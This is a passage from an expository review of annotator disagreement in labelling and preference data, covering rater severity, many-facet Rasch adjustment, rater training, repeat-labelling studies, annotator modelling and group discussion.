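This is the law of total variance, multiplied by four so that the maximum is 1. If every rater answers 0.5, the score is 1 and all of it comes from individual uncertainty. If half the raters are sure the rule permits the case and the other half are sure it doesn't, the score is also 1, but all of it comes from differences between raters.

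Drafters sometimes leave a rule vague on purpose, so that people who disagree about particular cases can all support it. Dong and colleagues tested for this effect in two large public discussions, using AI models to simulate the raters, and found that more ambiguous statements did not win broader support. If that holds for AI developers, a vague principle in a constitution creates disagreement among annotators without winning broader agreement on the principle.

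### Strictness or a different reading

If two judges differ only in severity, the stricter one should flag everything the more lenient one flags, plus some more. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides data to check this. The study tested OpenAI's published model specification with requests that set two values against each other, such as a homeschooling parent's request for a science curriculum without evolution. Three AI models then judged whether 5,000 answers complied with the specification, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42.

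Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%, but this difference in strictness explains only part of their disagreement. They disagreed on 32.5% of the answers: Claude flagged about 22.5% that o3 cleared, and o3 flagged about 10% that Claude cleared. If Claude had only been stricter, they would have disagreed on 12.6%. In the homeschooling case, Claude flagged the omission of evolution as a violation of the requirement to be factual, while o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false. o3 was stricter on an answer about how banks assess loans, because the answer lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

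People may not be able to use all the detail that rule writers add to reduce disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes category definitions written at Cisco, one of which is over 300 lines long. Three people and three AI models applied the same definitions to 392 test conversations. For hate speech, the people were not unanimous on 2.3% of conversations and the models on 1.4%. For non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, the figures were 30.1% and 8.4%.

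Berlin and Swanda think that long definitions exceed human working memory, so people fall back on intuition. In cases where most people disagreed with most models, they found that people had often put a conversation in a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without working through the rule. That fits their explanation, but they didn't test it by varying the length of the definitions people read. The comparison also favours the models, because the company had refined these definitions by fixing passages on which AI models disagreed, and nobody had done the same for passages that confused people.

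### Frame-of-reference training

People can learn a standard by practising it, which may work better than reading 300 lines of instructions. Much of the evidence comes from performance appraisal, in which managers or assessors rate people's work. Early training programmes warned raters about common errors such as leniency and the halo effect, where a good impression in one area raises the scores in others. The warnings reduced these errors but barely improved accuracy. A rater who has learned to distrust similar scores may vary them even for an employee who is good at everything.

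Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard instead. A typical session takes less than an hour:

1. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality to be rated, such as decisiveness, and explains the scale.
2. The group discusses what kinds of behaviour deserve a high, middling or low score.
3. Everyone watches a video of someone at work and rates the person.
4. The trainer writes the ratings on a board and the group discusses the differences.
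5. The trainer reveals the target scores, which experts have agreed in advance, and explains the reasons for them.

In experiments, researchers then show new videos to trained and untrained raters and measure how close each rater's scores come to the experts'. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the results of such experiments and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and found a smaller average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained raters.

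Roch and colleagues found that training produced some of its largest gains in differential accuracy, which uses the correlation between a rater's scores for different people and the experts' scores for the same people. A correlation doesn't change if a rater gives everyone one point too few, so a very harsh rater can still get a perfect result on this measure. Training seems to be especially good at getting raters to see the same differences between people, even if their scores still differ.

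### Training essay raters

Language tests show the same pattern more directly, because each rater marks many essays and researchers can estimate severity and consistency separately. Weigle (1998) studied eight new and eight experienced raters of an English placement test at UCLA before and after training. The new raters were initially harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones, and training narrowed both gaps. Most raters became more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Weigle concluded that training is better at making each rater self-consistent than at making different raters give the same scores.

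The effects of training may also fade. Lumley and McNamara (1995) compared ratings of a speaking test for health professionals from training sessions about 18 months apart and from a later live test. Raters still differed in harshness after training, and some became harsher or more lenient between occasions, so the study recommended retraining raters before each test. Congdon and McQueen (2000) found changes within a single marking job. Of the trained raters who marked the writing of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days, ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

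A company that trains its annotators once, at the start of a contract, should expect them to differ somewhat in severity from the beginning and to develop new differences later. But when an annotator is consistently severe, an analyst can remove the resulting disagreement without training anyone.

### Adjusting the scores instead of the raters

Testing organisations make this adjustment with the many-facet Rasch model. The "facets" are the things that affect a score, usually the writer, the task and the rater. For a particular essay, the model assumes that

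ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability that the essay gets a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the probability that it gets a score of k−1, so the left-hand side is the log-odds of the higher score over the lower one. B is the writer's ability, D is the difficulty of the task, C is the rater's severity and F_k is a threshold that reflects how hard it is to get from a score of k−1 to a score of k. A rater who is one unit more severe has the same effect on the score as a task that is one unit harder.

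For example, two raters score a writer with an ability of 0 on tasks with a difficulty of 0, using a scale from 0 to 2 with thresholds of −1 for the first step and 1 for the second. One rater is lenient (C = −1) and the other is severe (C = 1). With the lenient rater, the log-odds are 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for a score of 1 rather than 0, and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for a score of 2 rather than 1. The probabilities of scores of 0, 1 and 2 are then 6%, 47% and 47%, and the average score is 1.4. With the severe rater, the log-odds are 0 and −2, the probabilities are 47%, 47% and 6%, and the average score is 0.6.

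An analyst who knows the raters' severities from other essays can adjust for them when estimating the writer's ability. An average of 1.4 from the lenient rater and an average of 0.6 from the severe one both imply an ability of 0. This adjustment removes the apparent disagreement about the writer in the raw scores, even though neither rater has changed their mind, discussed the essays or learned anything new.

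The adjustment doesn't remove every disagreement. Suppose a second writer gets the opposite scores:

| | Lenient rater's average | Severe rater's average | Ability implied by the lenient rater | Ability implied by the severe rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second writer | 0.6 | 1.4 | −2 | 2 |

The raw gap is 0.8 points for both writers, but adjusting for rater severity widens it for the second. The usually lenient rater dislikes this writer's essays and the usually severe one likes them, so they must be responding to different things in the writing. The model is probably most useful for separating these two cases when deciding which disagreement is reducible.

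The model requires raters to mark some of the same essays or be linked through other raters. Otherwise, a harsh rater looks the same as one who happened to get weak essays. Analysts usually set average severity to zero, so an adjusted score estimates what an average member of the panel would give. If the whole panel is too harsh, the adjusted scores will be too low. Using a single severity estimate for each rater also requires severity to be stable, but Congdon and McQueen found that it wasn't.

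Safety labels are good candidates for severity correction, because an annotator who decides whether one answer is safe can be strict or lenient. But when an annotator compares two answers, the same severity lowers both scores and cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so general harshness cannot explain why two annotators prefer different answers. It could still affect how many pairs they call ties, or the gap between two separate ratings when a generous annotator gives both answers the highest score. The remaining explanations for opposite choices are slips and differences in information, criteria or taste, none of which severity correction will fix.

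### Agreement is not validity

Telling annotators always to prefer the shorter answer would raise agreement without revealing which answer they like. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a longer answer and 40% a shorter one, but 95% follow the instruction. Agreement would rise from 52% to about 90%. A reward model fitted to the original votes would score the longer answer 0.41 higher, while one fitted to the new votes would score the shorter answer 2.9 higher. The second dataset would look much more reliable, but a chatbot trained on it would move strongly towards answers that most people like less.

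The same thing can happen with more sensible guidelines. He and colleagues found that telling AI judges how to interpret a rule usually made their verdicts more consistent. Yet in some conversations, a narrow reading and a broad reading of the same rule produced opposite verdicts. A developer could reduce disagreement by choosing either reading, but greater consistency wouldn't show which was right.

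Rater training has a similar problem. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters to score as experts do, and researchers judge its accuracy by how closely the raters' scores match the experts'. This improves ratings if the experts are right, but it also spreads any prejudice they share. Even measured against the experts' scores, training can raise agreement between raters without making them more accurate. *Rater training* reports an experiment that separated the parts of such training, in which the content of the lessons had this effect, while repeated practice ratings did improve accuracy.

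Whether instructions should dictate the answer depends on what the labels are for. If a company wants to know which comments break its policy, the policy defines the right answer, and an annotator who applies a personal view of hate speech is making a mistake. If the company wants to know which answers people prefer, a rule that dictates the choice removes the information it is trying to collect. Instructions can also make the question more precise without dictating the answer, for example by telling annotators to judge on behalf of someone in a hurry. Annotators may then agree more because they are answering the same question.

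That line is hard to draw in practice. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a rule often means making a moral choice. One principle they discuss is that answers should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Annotators apply it differently partly because the words are vague, but anyone who makes them precise has to decide whose idea of equality counts. Annotators who disagreed about equality will probably still disagree after the revision, even if their labels match.

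The experiment by Röttger and colleagues illustrates how much disagreement a rule can hide. Annotators asked for their personal opinions disagreed on about 26% of tweets, while those given detailed guidelines disagreed on 6%. Because annotators were assigned to groups at random, the second group would presumably also have disagreed on about 26% if asked for their opinions. The guidelines may have changed some of their opinions about what is hateful, or they may have kept their opinions and applied somebody else's rule. Asking the same annotators for both their own opinion of each tweet and its label under the guidelines would have shown which.

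## Differences between people and inconsistency within one person

Annotators who have all the relevant facts and apply the same rule in the same way may still choose different answers. Their settled preferences may conflict, or one of them might choose answer A today and answer B next week. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask the same people the same question again.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

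In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide unwanted variation between judgements into level, pattern and occasion noise. Level noise comes from differences in judges' averages, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise comes from stable differences in how judges respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in how the same judge responds to the same case at different times.

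Suppose a panel gives a long chatbot answer an average of 7 out of 10. One annotator usually scores one point below the panel (her level). She also dislikes long answers, which lowers her score by another two points (her pattern). If she rated this answer many times, her average would be 4. This time she gives it 5, and the extra point is occasion noise. If level, pattern and occasion noise are independent, their variances add up to the total variance between judgements of the same item.

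The word "noise" suits all this in an insurance company, one of the book's examples, where a customer's premium shouldn't depend on which employee handles the file. It suits preference data less well, because a stable pattern may be the taste a developer wants to learn about.

Level noise is variation in severity between raters. Severity cancels out when an annotator compares two answers, so comparisons contain only pattern and occasion noise.

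### Estimating how often settled preferences conflict

Suppose annotators reverse their choice on 12% of repeated pairs, and two annotators disagree on 35% of pairs. The 23-point difference does not measure how often their usual preferences differ, because inconsistency also makes them agree on some pairs where those preferences conflict.

Assume instead that everyone has a settled preference on every pair and departs from it with the same probability e each time, independently. One person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so 2e(1 − e) = 0.12 and e is about 6.4%. Two people with the same settled preference disagree for the same reason and at the same rate, 12%. Two people with opposite preferences disagree unless exactly one of them slips, which gives 88%. If s is the share of cases in which two annotators have the same settled preference, then

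0.35 = 0.12s + 0.88(1 − s)

This gives s ≈ 0.70, so the two annotators hold opposite settled preferences in about 30% of cases. For any disagreement rate D and reversal rate R, the share of opposite preferences is (D − R) / (1 − 2R).

Perfectly consistent annotators would therefore still disagree on 30% of pairs, only five points fewer than before. In every 100 comparisons, slips create about eight disagreements between people who really agree and hide about four between people who don't.

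The estimate depends on its assumptions, and real annotators will break them:

| What is really happening | True share of opposite preferences | Estimate from 12% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators remember some earlier answers, and would otherwise reverse on 20% of repeats | 25% | 30% |
| 24% of annotators toss a coin every time and the rest never slip | 24%, among those who never slip | 30% |
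| Half the pairs are easy (2% reversals) and half are hard (22% reversals), and opposite preferences are more common on the hard ones (48% against 20%) | 34% | 30% |

Annotators who remember their earlier answers look more consistent than they are, so too much of the disagreement is attributed to stable differences between people. A careless minority has the same effect, because someone who chooses between two labels at random disagrees with everyone half the time but adds little to the average rate at which annotators reverse their answers. Hard items lead to an underestimate of stable differences, because slips can make people with conflicting views give the same label, and this happens most on items where such conflicts are common. A researcher can reduce these errors by leaving a long gap before repeating items and by calculating separate estimates for different kinds of item and annotator.

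### Choosing who gets a kidney

The largest repeat experiment covered here uses a task in which missing facts play little part. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw the same eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. The patients were invented, so there was nothing else to know about them. But the question set no standard for weighing these features, so each person had to decide how much a criminal record or a dependent child should count.

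Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average about two days apart. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' positions on the screen shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the analysis covers only them. They may be more conscientious than the average annotator, so the results may understate ordinary inconsistency.

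The repeated scenarios varied in difficulty. In one of the easiest, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but the other seven features all favoured the second. In the hardest, four features favoured each patient. For example, one had waited longer and had no criminal record, while the other had more dependents and would gain more years.

Keswani and colleagues identified each person's more common choice in a scenario and counted how often that person chose differently. The average rate ranged from 6% to 20% across the six scenarios and was significantly higher in scenarios with more trade-offs.

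A rate of 20% is higher than it sounds. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. These figures also differ from reversal rates, like the 12% in the example above, which measure how often a person's answers on two occasions differ. A person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on about 32% of pairs of occasions, and someone who departs from it 6% of the time will do so on about 11%.

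The researchers also estimated how hard each scenario was for each participant by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that person's choices on other scenarios and measuring how close the two patients' scores were. People were less consistent when the scores were close, when they relied on more features and, modestly, when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not just random noise, because it is related to how people made their decisions.

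That conclusion doesn't follow from the link between reversals and difficulty, because purely random errors would produce the same link. In a random utility model, someone with a 90% chance of choosing the first patient reverses on 18% of repeats, and someone with a 60% chance reverses on 48%. The random part is equally large in both cases, but it changes the choice more often when the two patients' scores are close.

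### A change of mind or a slip

A participant might reverse their answer because they have thought more about criminal records and now believe these shouldn't count. An AI system that allocates kidneys on that person's behalf should probably follow the new view. Another participant might reverse their answer because they were tired, and the system should ignore that change.

Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting changes by fitting a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session and checking how often that person's models would make the same choice. The models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models fitted to so few answers will differ somewhat by chance, but chance alone wouldn't make them differ more over longer gaps.

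The researchers then split participants at the median for answer consistency and for model consistency. Most people were above both medians (147) or below both (153). People with consistent answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those below both medians kept using many features, and their feature weights shifted a lot. The paper reports a strong correlation (0.74) between that shift and the session number, but this is weak evidence of change because the shift is measured as a running total of squared changes across sessions, which can only rise.

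Even a clear trend is hard to interpret. People who rely on fewer features over time may have worked out what matters to them, which psychologists call preference construction. Or they may be tired, and look only at the first things they care about to get through 60 comparisons. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should follow the later choices if people have formed a clearer view, and perhaps the earlier ones if they are tired, but can't tell from the choices alone which is happening. They call this a fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices and recommend collecting people's reasons too.

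The order of someone's answers can help a little in distinguishing a change of mind from guessing. Suppose a person sees the same item twice in each of three sessions. Someone who changed their mind might answer AA, AA, BB, while someone who was guessing might answer AB, BA, AB. A change that persists isn't a momentary slip, but it could still come from tiredness or a shortcut adopted to save time. Researchers could also show people both of their answers and ask which one they stand by, though people may only defend whichever answer appeals to them that day.

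The inconsistency made choices harder to predict. When models trained on one person's choices were tested on that person's other choices, their error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were inconsistent on both measures than for people who were consistent on both. For the inconsistent group, errors also increased with the number of comparisons since training, for three of the four training sessions. A reward model trained once would also become less accurate over time if its annotators kept changing their minds.

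### Labelling the same text twice

People might be more consistent when labelling language than when weighing moral trade-offs, as in the kidney study. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) tested this by having crowd workers label 50 items from each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Thirty people started and 16 finished. All the items came from existing datasets in which the original annotators had disagreed a lot.

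| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to anything? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, and they were only slightly more likely to agree with their own earlier labels than with another person's. The formula from the 12% and 35% example works for the two tasks with only two labels. For offensiveness, where people disagreed with each other on 31.7% of items and reversed their own labels on 25.6%, it implies that only about 12% of pairs of annotators held opposite settled views. For the task about phrases, it implies 7%. These estimates are rough because they rest on small differences between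 large numbers and on only 16 people. The items were also chosen for being contentious, so opposite views should have been most common there. Even so, a perspectivist who kept every label in the offensiveness data as a sincere point of view would probably be keeping a lot of temporary variation in people's judgments.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to diagnose items from the two kinds of agreement. If people disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably subjective, and if they also disagree with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. By this test, 14.5% of the items were subjective and 36.5% were ambiguous or difficult. Two researchers then classified the items by reading them, but their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement scores. Agreement between the two researchers was also low, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on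 the task, so the result may be due more to their unreliable classifications than to a flaw in the test.

Self-agreement is rarely measured. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers that reported it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. In most of those whose timing was clear, annotators saw the repeated items within a single session, when they may still have remembered their answers. Two of the 56 papers compared different intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from one week to a month, and both found that people became less consistent as the gap grew. Fading memory or a gradual change in standards would explain this.

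Expertise doesn't necessarily make an annotator consistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert had invented the labels and did the task three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segments began in much the same places each time, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29.

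In two of the myths, the expert often used the same functions in much the same order but started them one step earlier or later. The formula assumes that slips are independent, but these were not, because one decision to start "disruption" a little later can change several labels. Although one reader is weak evidence about people in general, the result shows that someone can be consistent about one question and inconsistent about another while reading the same text. It therefore makes little sense to give an annotator one overall reliability score.

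### Predicting labels from who the annotator is

If part of the disagreement is stable, a model given information about the annotators should be able to predict it. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority voting can turn such regularities into noise. Suppose two posts contain the same phrase but are labeled by different people. If most of the first post's annotators find the phrase offensive and most of the second's don't, the majority labels contradict each other even if every annotator was consistent. Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately. Across seven tasks, it predicted the majority label at least as well as a model trained on majority labels, and the spread of its predictions better predicted where people would disagree.

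Demographic group is the easiest thing to record about an annotator, but it explains surprisingly little about how they label. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (*Beyond Demographics*, 2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators, who rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the person's ID number.

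When the model was trained on other labels from the same annotators, demographics improved its predictions a little, and annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The small gain for familiar annotators apparently came from identifying individuals. Of the 261 people who rated how intimate tweets were, 16 were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but many others had a combination of traits that nobody else shared. Demographics mainly helped with the people whose combination was unique, because it worked like an ID number. A 2023 study by some of the same researchers had also found that demographics add nothing once a model is given the annotator's identity. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite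 an experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and IDs made them worse.

Four traits describe a person only crudely. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators' moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their region or culture did. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to put such values into words in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used this description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information reduced the prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual rating) for people the model had never seen.

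Examples of a person's own ratings were the most useful. In all four large datasets, the written profiles retained more than 70% of the improvement that the examples gave. Demographics gave little or no improvement except in a survey of American political opinions, where knowing someone's party or ideology helped a lot.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few groups, each with a single profile. Two groups retained 60% of the improvement in a dataset on toxic chatbot conversations and 51% in the political survey. In the survey, the groups were mostly liberals and conservatives. In the toxicity data, the two profiles described people who tolerate a lot and people who are easily troubled, so much of what the model could predict there was differences in strictness (level noise). Small numbers of groups worked less well for moral judgements and hate speech.

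The 70% is a share of the improvement that the examples made possible, so it doesn't mean that values explain 70% of disagreement. A profile also doesn't have to describe a value. One profile of chatbot users says the person "appreciates simplicity", which might be a taste or a habit of picturing a hurried reader. An annotator who always imagines a beginner, or always misreads the same instruction, will be just as predictable as one with strong convictions. Repeats and profiles can show that a difference is stable, but calling it a value difference also requires evidence that the annotators had the same facts and understood the task the same way.

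Inconsistency limits how accurate any such model can be. If people reverse on 25.6% of repeats, as they did when judging offensiveness, they depart from their settled label about 15% of the time. Even a model that knew everyone's settled labels would then be wrong on about 15% of new ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that profiles could help separate uncertainty due to not knowing a person's values from aleatoric variation among people who share them. But that variation would include the effects of different assumptions about an item and of values missing from the profile, as well as inconsistency.

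### Whether inconsistency is irreducible

Inconsistency within one person looks like the best candidate for irreducible noise, but the circumstances of two answers are never quite the same. Xu and Jurgens list item order, fatigue and satisficing (settling for an acceptable answer to save effort) among the things that shift people's responses over time. A labelling system could record the time, the number of items already done and what came just before, and could ask a short question about the annotator's mood.

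Such a record reduces uncertainty only if it helps predict which answer a participant will give. The difficulty of a kidney scenario indicates that a participant is likely to reverse their choice, which helps a developer decide which choices to trust, but it doesn't help predict whether the next answer will be A or B. An annotator's tendency to choose whichever answer is on the left would be much more useful for that prediction.

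Suppose an annotator has firm preferences on 76% of pairs and picks the left-hand answer on the other 24%. If the sides are shuffled when pairs are repeated, the annotator reverses on half of those, or 12% of all repeats. A model that knows the layout could predict all of these reversals, so none is irreducible. A developer could also remove them by always showing the same answer on the left. The annotator would then seem perfectly consistent, but 24% of the labels would reflect the answer's position.

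Fatigue is easier to control than to model. A company could randomly assign annotators to shorter or longer sessions and compare reversal rates. If the rate was lower in the shorter sessions, then shortening sessions can reduce that part of the inconsistency. If it wasn't, mood or attention might still be responsible.

Developers can also reduce inconsistency without knowing its cause, by asking each person several times and keeping the most common answer. If slips are independent, asking three times would cut the reversal rate in the first example from 12% to about 2%. Disagreement between people would fall only from 35% to 31%, because most of it came from settled differences of opinion. In the offensiveness data, the same step would lower disagreement from about 32% to 21%. Three answers cost three times as much as one, and the real gains would be smaller because annotators who remember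 their first answer will repeat it. Still, occasional slips are irreducible only for someone who has to rely on a single answer, while asking again won't resolve disagreement between people with firmly opposed preferences.

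## Discussion among annotators

Repeating a question leaves firm differences between annotators in place, but annotators might resolve some of these by explaining their labels to each other.

Suppose a group has to decide whether a sentence expresses the claim that Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian agent, lived in London. According to the sentence, he died of poisoning "in his home in London". Most of the group choose "expressed" and one annotator chooses "not expressed". Discussion could change that annotator's label in several ways:

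- Someone points out the word "home", which the annotator had skimmed past.
- The annotator had assumed that this was a holiday home, and drops the assumption when the others ask where it came from.
- The annotator had counted only what a sentence states outright, and the group finds in the instructions that clear implications count too.
- The annotator gets tired of arguing and votes with the others.

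During discussion, an annotator can point out a word that another missed, a baseless assumption or a misunderstood definition. If an annotator instead gives way to pressure without learning anything about the sentence, the disagreement is only hidden. The final label is the same in either case.

### An experiment with an "irresolvable" option

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had 316 crowd workers discuss two kinds of text. In the sarcasm task, workers decided whether each of 40 Amazon reviews was sarcastic. The reviews came from a dataset whose five original annotators had split three to two on each one. In the relation task, workers decided whether each of 40 sentences expressed that a person had lived or died in a place, with a definition on the screen.

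Each worker first labelled ten items alone. The software then formed groups of three in which two workers had chosen one label and the third had chosen the other. They discussed the item by text chat in two rounds, and each had to write at least one comment per round. Each member then privately chose one of the two original labels or a third option, "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same original label. After dropouts, the analysis covered 308 groups, of which 206 had three active members and 102 had two, one on each side.

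Schaekermann and colleagues do not report the overall share of cases resolved, but one of their tests implies a minimum for the 136 groups that began with a two-to-one split. The test compared how many of these groups settled on the majority's label with how many did anything else. The published statistic is consistent with either 63 or 73 groups settling on the majority's label. At least 46% of the groups therefore resolved their case, and the share is higher if any settled on the minority's label.

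Few workers chose "irresolvable". *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and counted 104 such votes, about 3% of the labels in each task. That percentage includes labels on items that needed no discussion, so the share among discussed items was higher.

Schaekermann and colleagues conclude from the nearly even split that their method discouraged people from simply following the majority. The split is weak evidence for this, because "anything else" combines groups that stayed divided with groups that the dissenter won over. The result could have been the same even if every resolved group had followed the majority. The payment scheme also favoured agreement. Workers could earn an extra 50 cents for a case only if the whole group chose the correct answer, so a dissenter who held out could cost everyone the bonus.

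Discussion improved accuracy in the relation task, where 25 sentences had official answers. In two smaller control conditions, workers reconsidered their labels without talking. One group of 26 saw who had agreed and disagreed with them, and another group of 24 only took a second look. Neither group did significantly better than the initial labels. Workers who had a discussion scored significantly higher than both control groups and the initial labels, so the conversation itself seems to have helped. However, the scores left out labels that workers changed to "irresolvable", which would exaggerate the benefit of discussion if workers used that option on items they would otherwise have got wrong.

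The improvement also looks small across the whole dataset. Khadar and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.9% across 1,003 labels on 21 of the sentences. Some of those labels needed no discussion, which lowers the average gain, but workers were still wrong about half the time.

### Which disagreements groups resolved

Before the discussion, Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers why others might disagree with them. In the relation task, 49% expected missing context to be a cause and 18% expected contradictory evidence. In the sarcasm task, the figures were 4% and 43%. After the discussion, 43% of workers in the sarcasm task and 28% in the relation task blamed a fuzzy definition.

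The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to find what predicted whether a group would resolve its case. The table converts their coefficients into probabilities for a group that would otherwise have a 50% chance.

| Change in the group or case | Chance of resolution |
|---|---|
| All members call the case a matter of taste, instead of none | 10% |
| All members blame a fuzzy definition, instead of none | 19% |
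| All members blame contradictory evidence, instead of none | 19% |
| All members write equal amounts, instead of one writing almost nothing | 18% |
| Three members split two to one, instead of two members who disagree | 34% |
| The task is sarcasm instead of relations | 65% (not significant) |

These figures suggest that discussion works badly when annotators have nothing to point out to each other. But workers named the causes of their disagreements after discussing them, and those who had just failed to persuade each other had good reason to call the question a matter of taste. Disagreement caused by a fuzzy definition can also be reduced by other means. The workers had no authority to define sarcasm, but the researchers could have defined it by adding one sentence to the instructions.

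The relation task had a definition and official answers, yet its disagreements were not significantly easier to resolve than those about sarcasm, and the estimate suggests they were harder. This comparison is hard to interpret because the model controls for how many members blamed taste, definitions or conflicting evidence, and these causes are much of what makes sarcasm subjective. Separate resolution rates for the two tasks would be more informative. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about Kraus and Kroll's proposal to use task type to decide which disagreements are errors.

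It is also surprising that groups resolved fewer cases when their members contributed equally, since balanced participation is usually considered a sign of good discussion. In the unbalanced groups, one member may have noticed something and explained it, leaving the others little to add. Members may also have contributed more equally when they could not agree, because everyone kept arguing. It seems less likely that a dominant member wore the others down in the unbalanced groups. Those groups should then have often agreed on wrong answers, but among resolved cases with an official answer, they were more likely to be right.

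Group size alone can explain the lower resolution rate in three-person groups. If each member independently had a 30% chance of switching labels, a divided pair would reach agreement 42% of the time, and a group split two to one would do so 21% of the time.

Groups that attributed their disagreement to missing context were more likely to resolve the case correctly, though this attribution did not help predict whether they would resolve it at all. Everyone saw the same sentence, so nobody had been given the missing fact. Workers had been instructed not to infer what the sentence left out, so noticing the gap was probably enough to reach the official answer, "not expressed". In these cases, discussion seems to have clarified the labeling standard without adding any context.

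This limits what discussion could do for preference comparisons. In the coffee example, annotators might discover that they had pictured different askers, but they still wouldn't know who was asking. If they agreed to assume a healthy adult, their labels would match even though none of them knew whether the asker was healthy.

### Arguments without a group

Annotators can also read each other's reasons without meeting. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested this on difficult sentences about where people had lived. Workers who only labelled the sentences were right 59% of the time. Others had to justify each label and then read an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer, and their final labels were right 71% of the time.

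More than half of this gain appeared before workers read anyone else's argument. The initial labels of workers who had to justify their answers were already 66% correct. Writing down a reason may have made them check the sentence more carefully, although Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that different kinds of workers stayed in the two conditions.

Their study also shows that persuading people is different from informing them. Workers changed their labels 46% of the time after reading an argument by the researchers and 20% of the time after reading one by another worker, but the changes prompted by the researchers were no more likely to be in the right direction. In an early version, bad arguments led almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments led to adopt one.

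The researchers therefore selected workers whose justifications used more complex language. Reading a counter-argument raised this group's accuracy from 63% to 78%. With these workers, the full system reached 84%, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a method like Dawid and Skene's that gives reliable workers more weight. Hiring more than three or four workers barely improved either voting method, because most workers were wrong about the hardest sentences. Exchanging reasons removed many of these errors.

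A live conversation may work better than a single written argument because people can answer their partner's specific objection. Khadar and colleagues cite Cicero, a system from 2019 that paired workers for discussion. On similar sentences, workers who talked improved by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who read one opposing argument. However, each conversation took nearly four minutes, while reading an argument took about 14 seconds. Workers who had talked also did somewhat better on new sentences they labelled alone, but that difference was not significant.

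### Medical experts

Discussion can produce complete agreement among experts. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, asked three certified sleep technologists to identify stages of sleep in recordings of patients' body signals. Each labelled 1,920 half-minute stretches, and they disagreed about 29% of them. They then met to discuss 30 of the disputed stretches, with no time limit. They could declare a case irresolvable, but they agreed on all 30.

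However, one technologist's original labels for those 30 stretches matched the group's decisions barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the other two. Across the whole dataset, this technologist had agreed with the other two about as well as those two agreed with each other. The technologist may have recognised mistakes in the labels for these stretches, or may have given way to colleagues. The group didn't simply adopt the majority's labels, since its decisions had a kappa of only 0.54 with the original majority vote.

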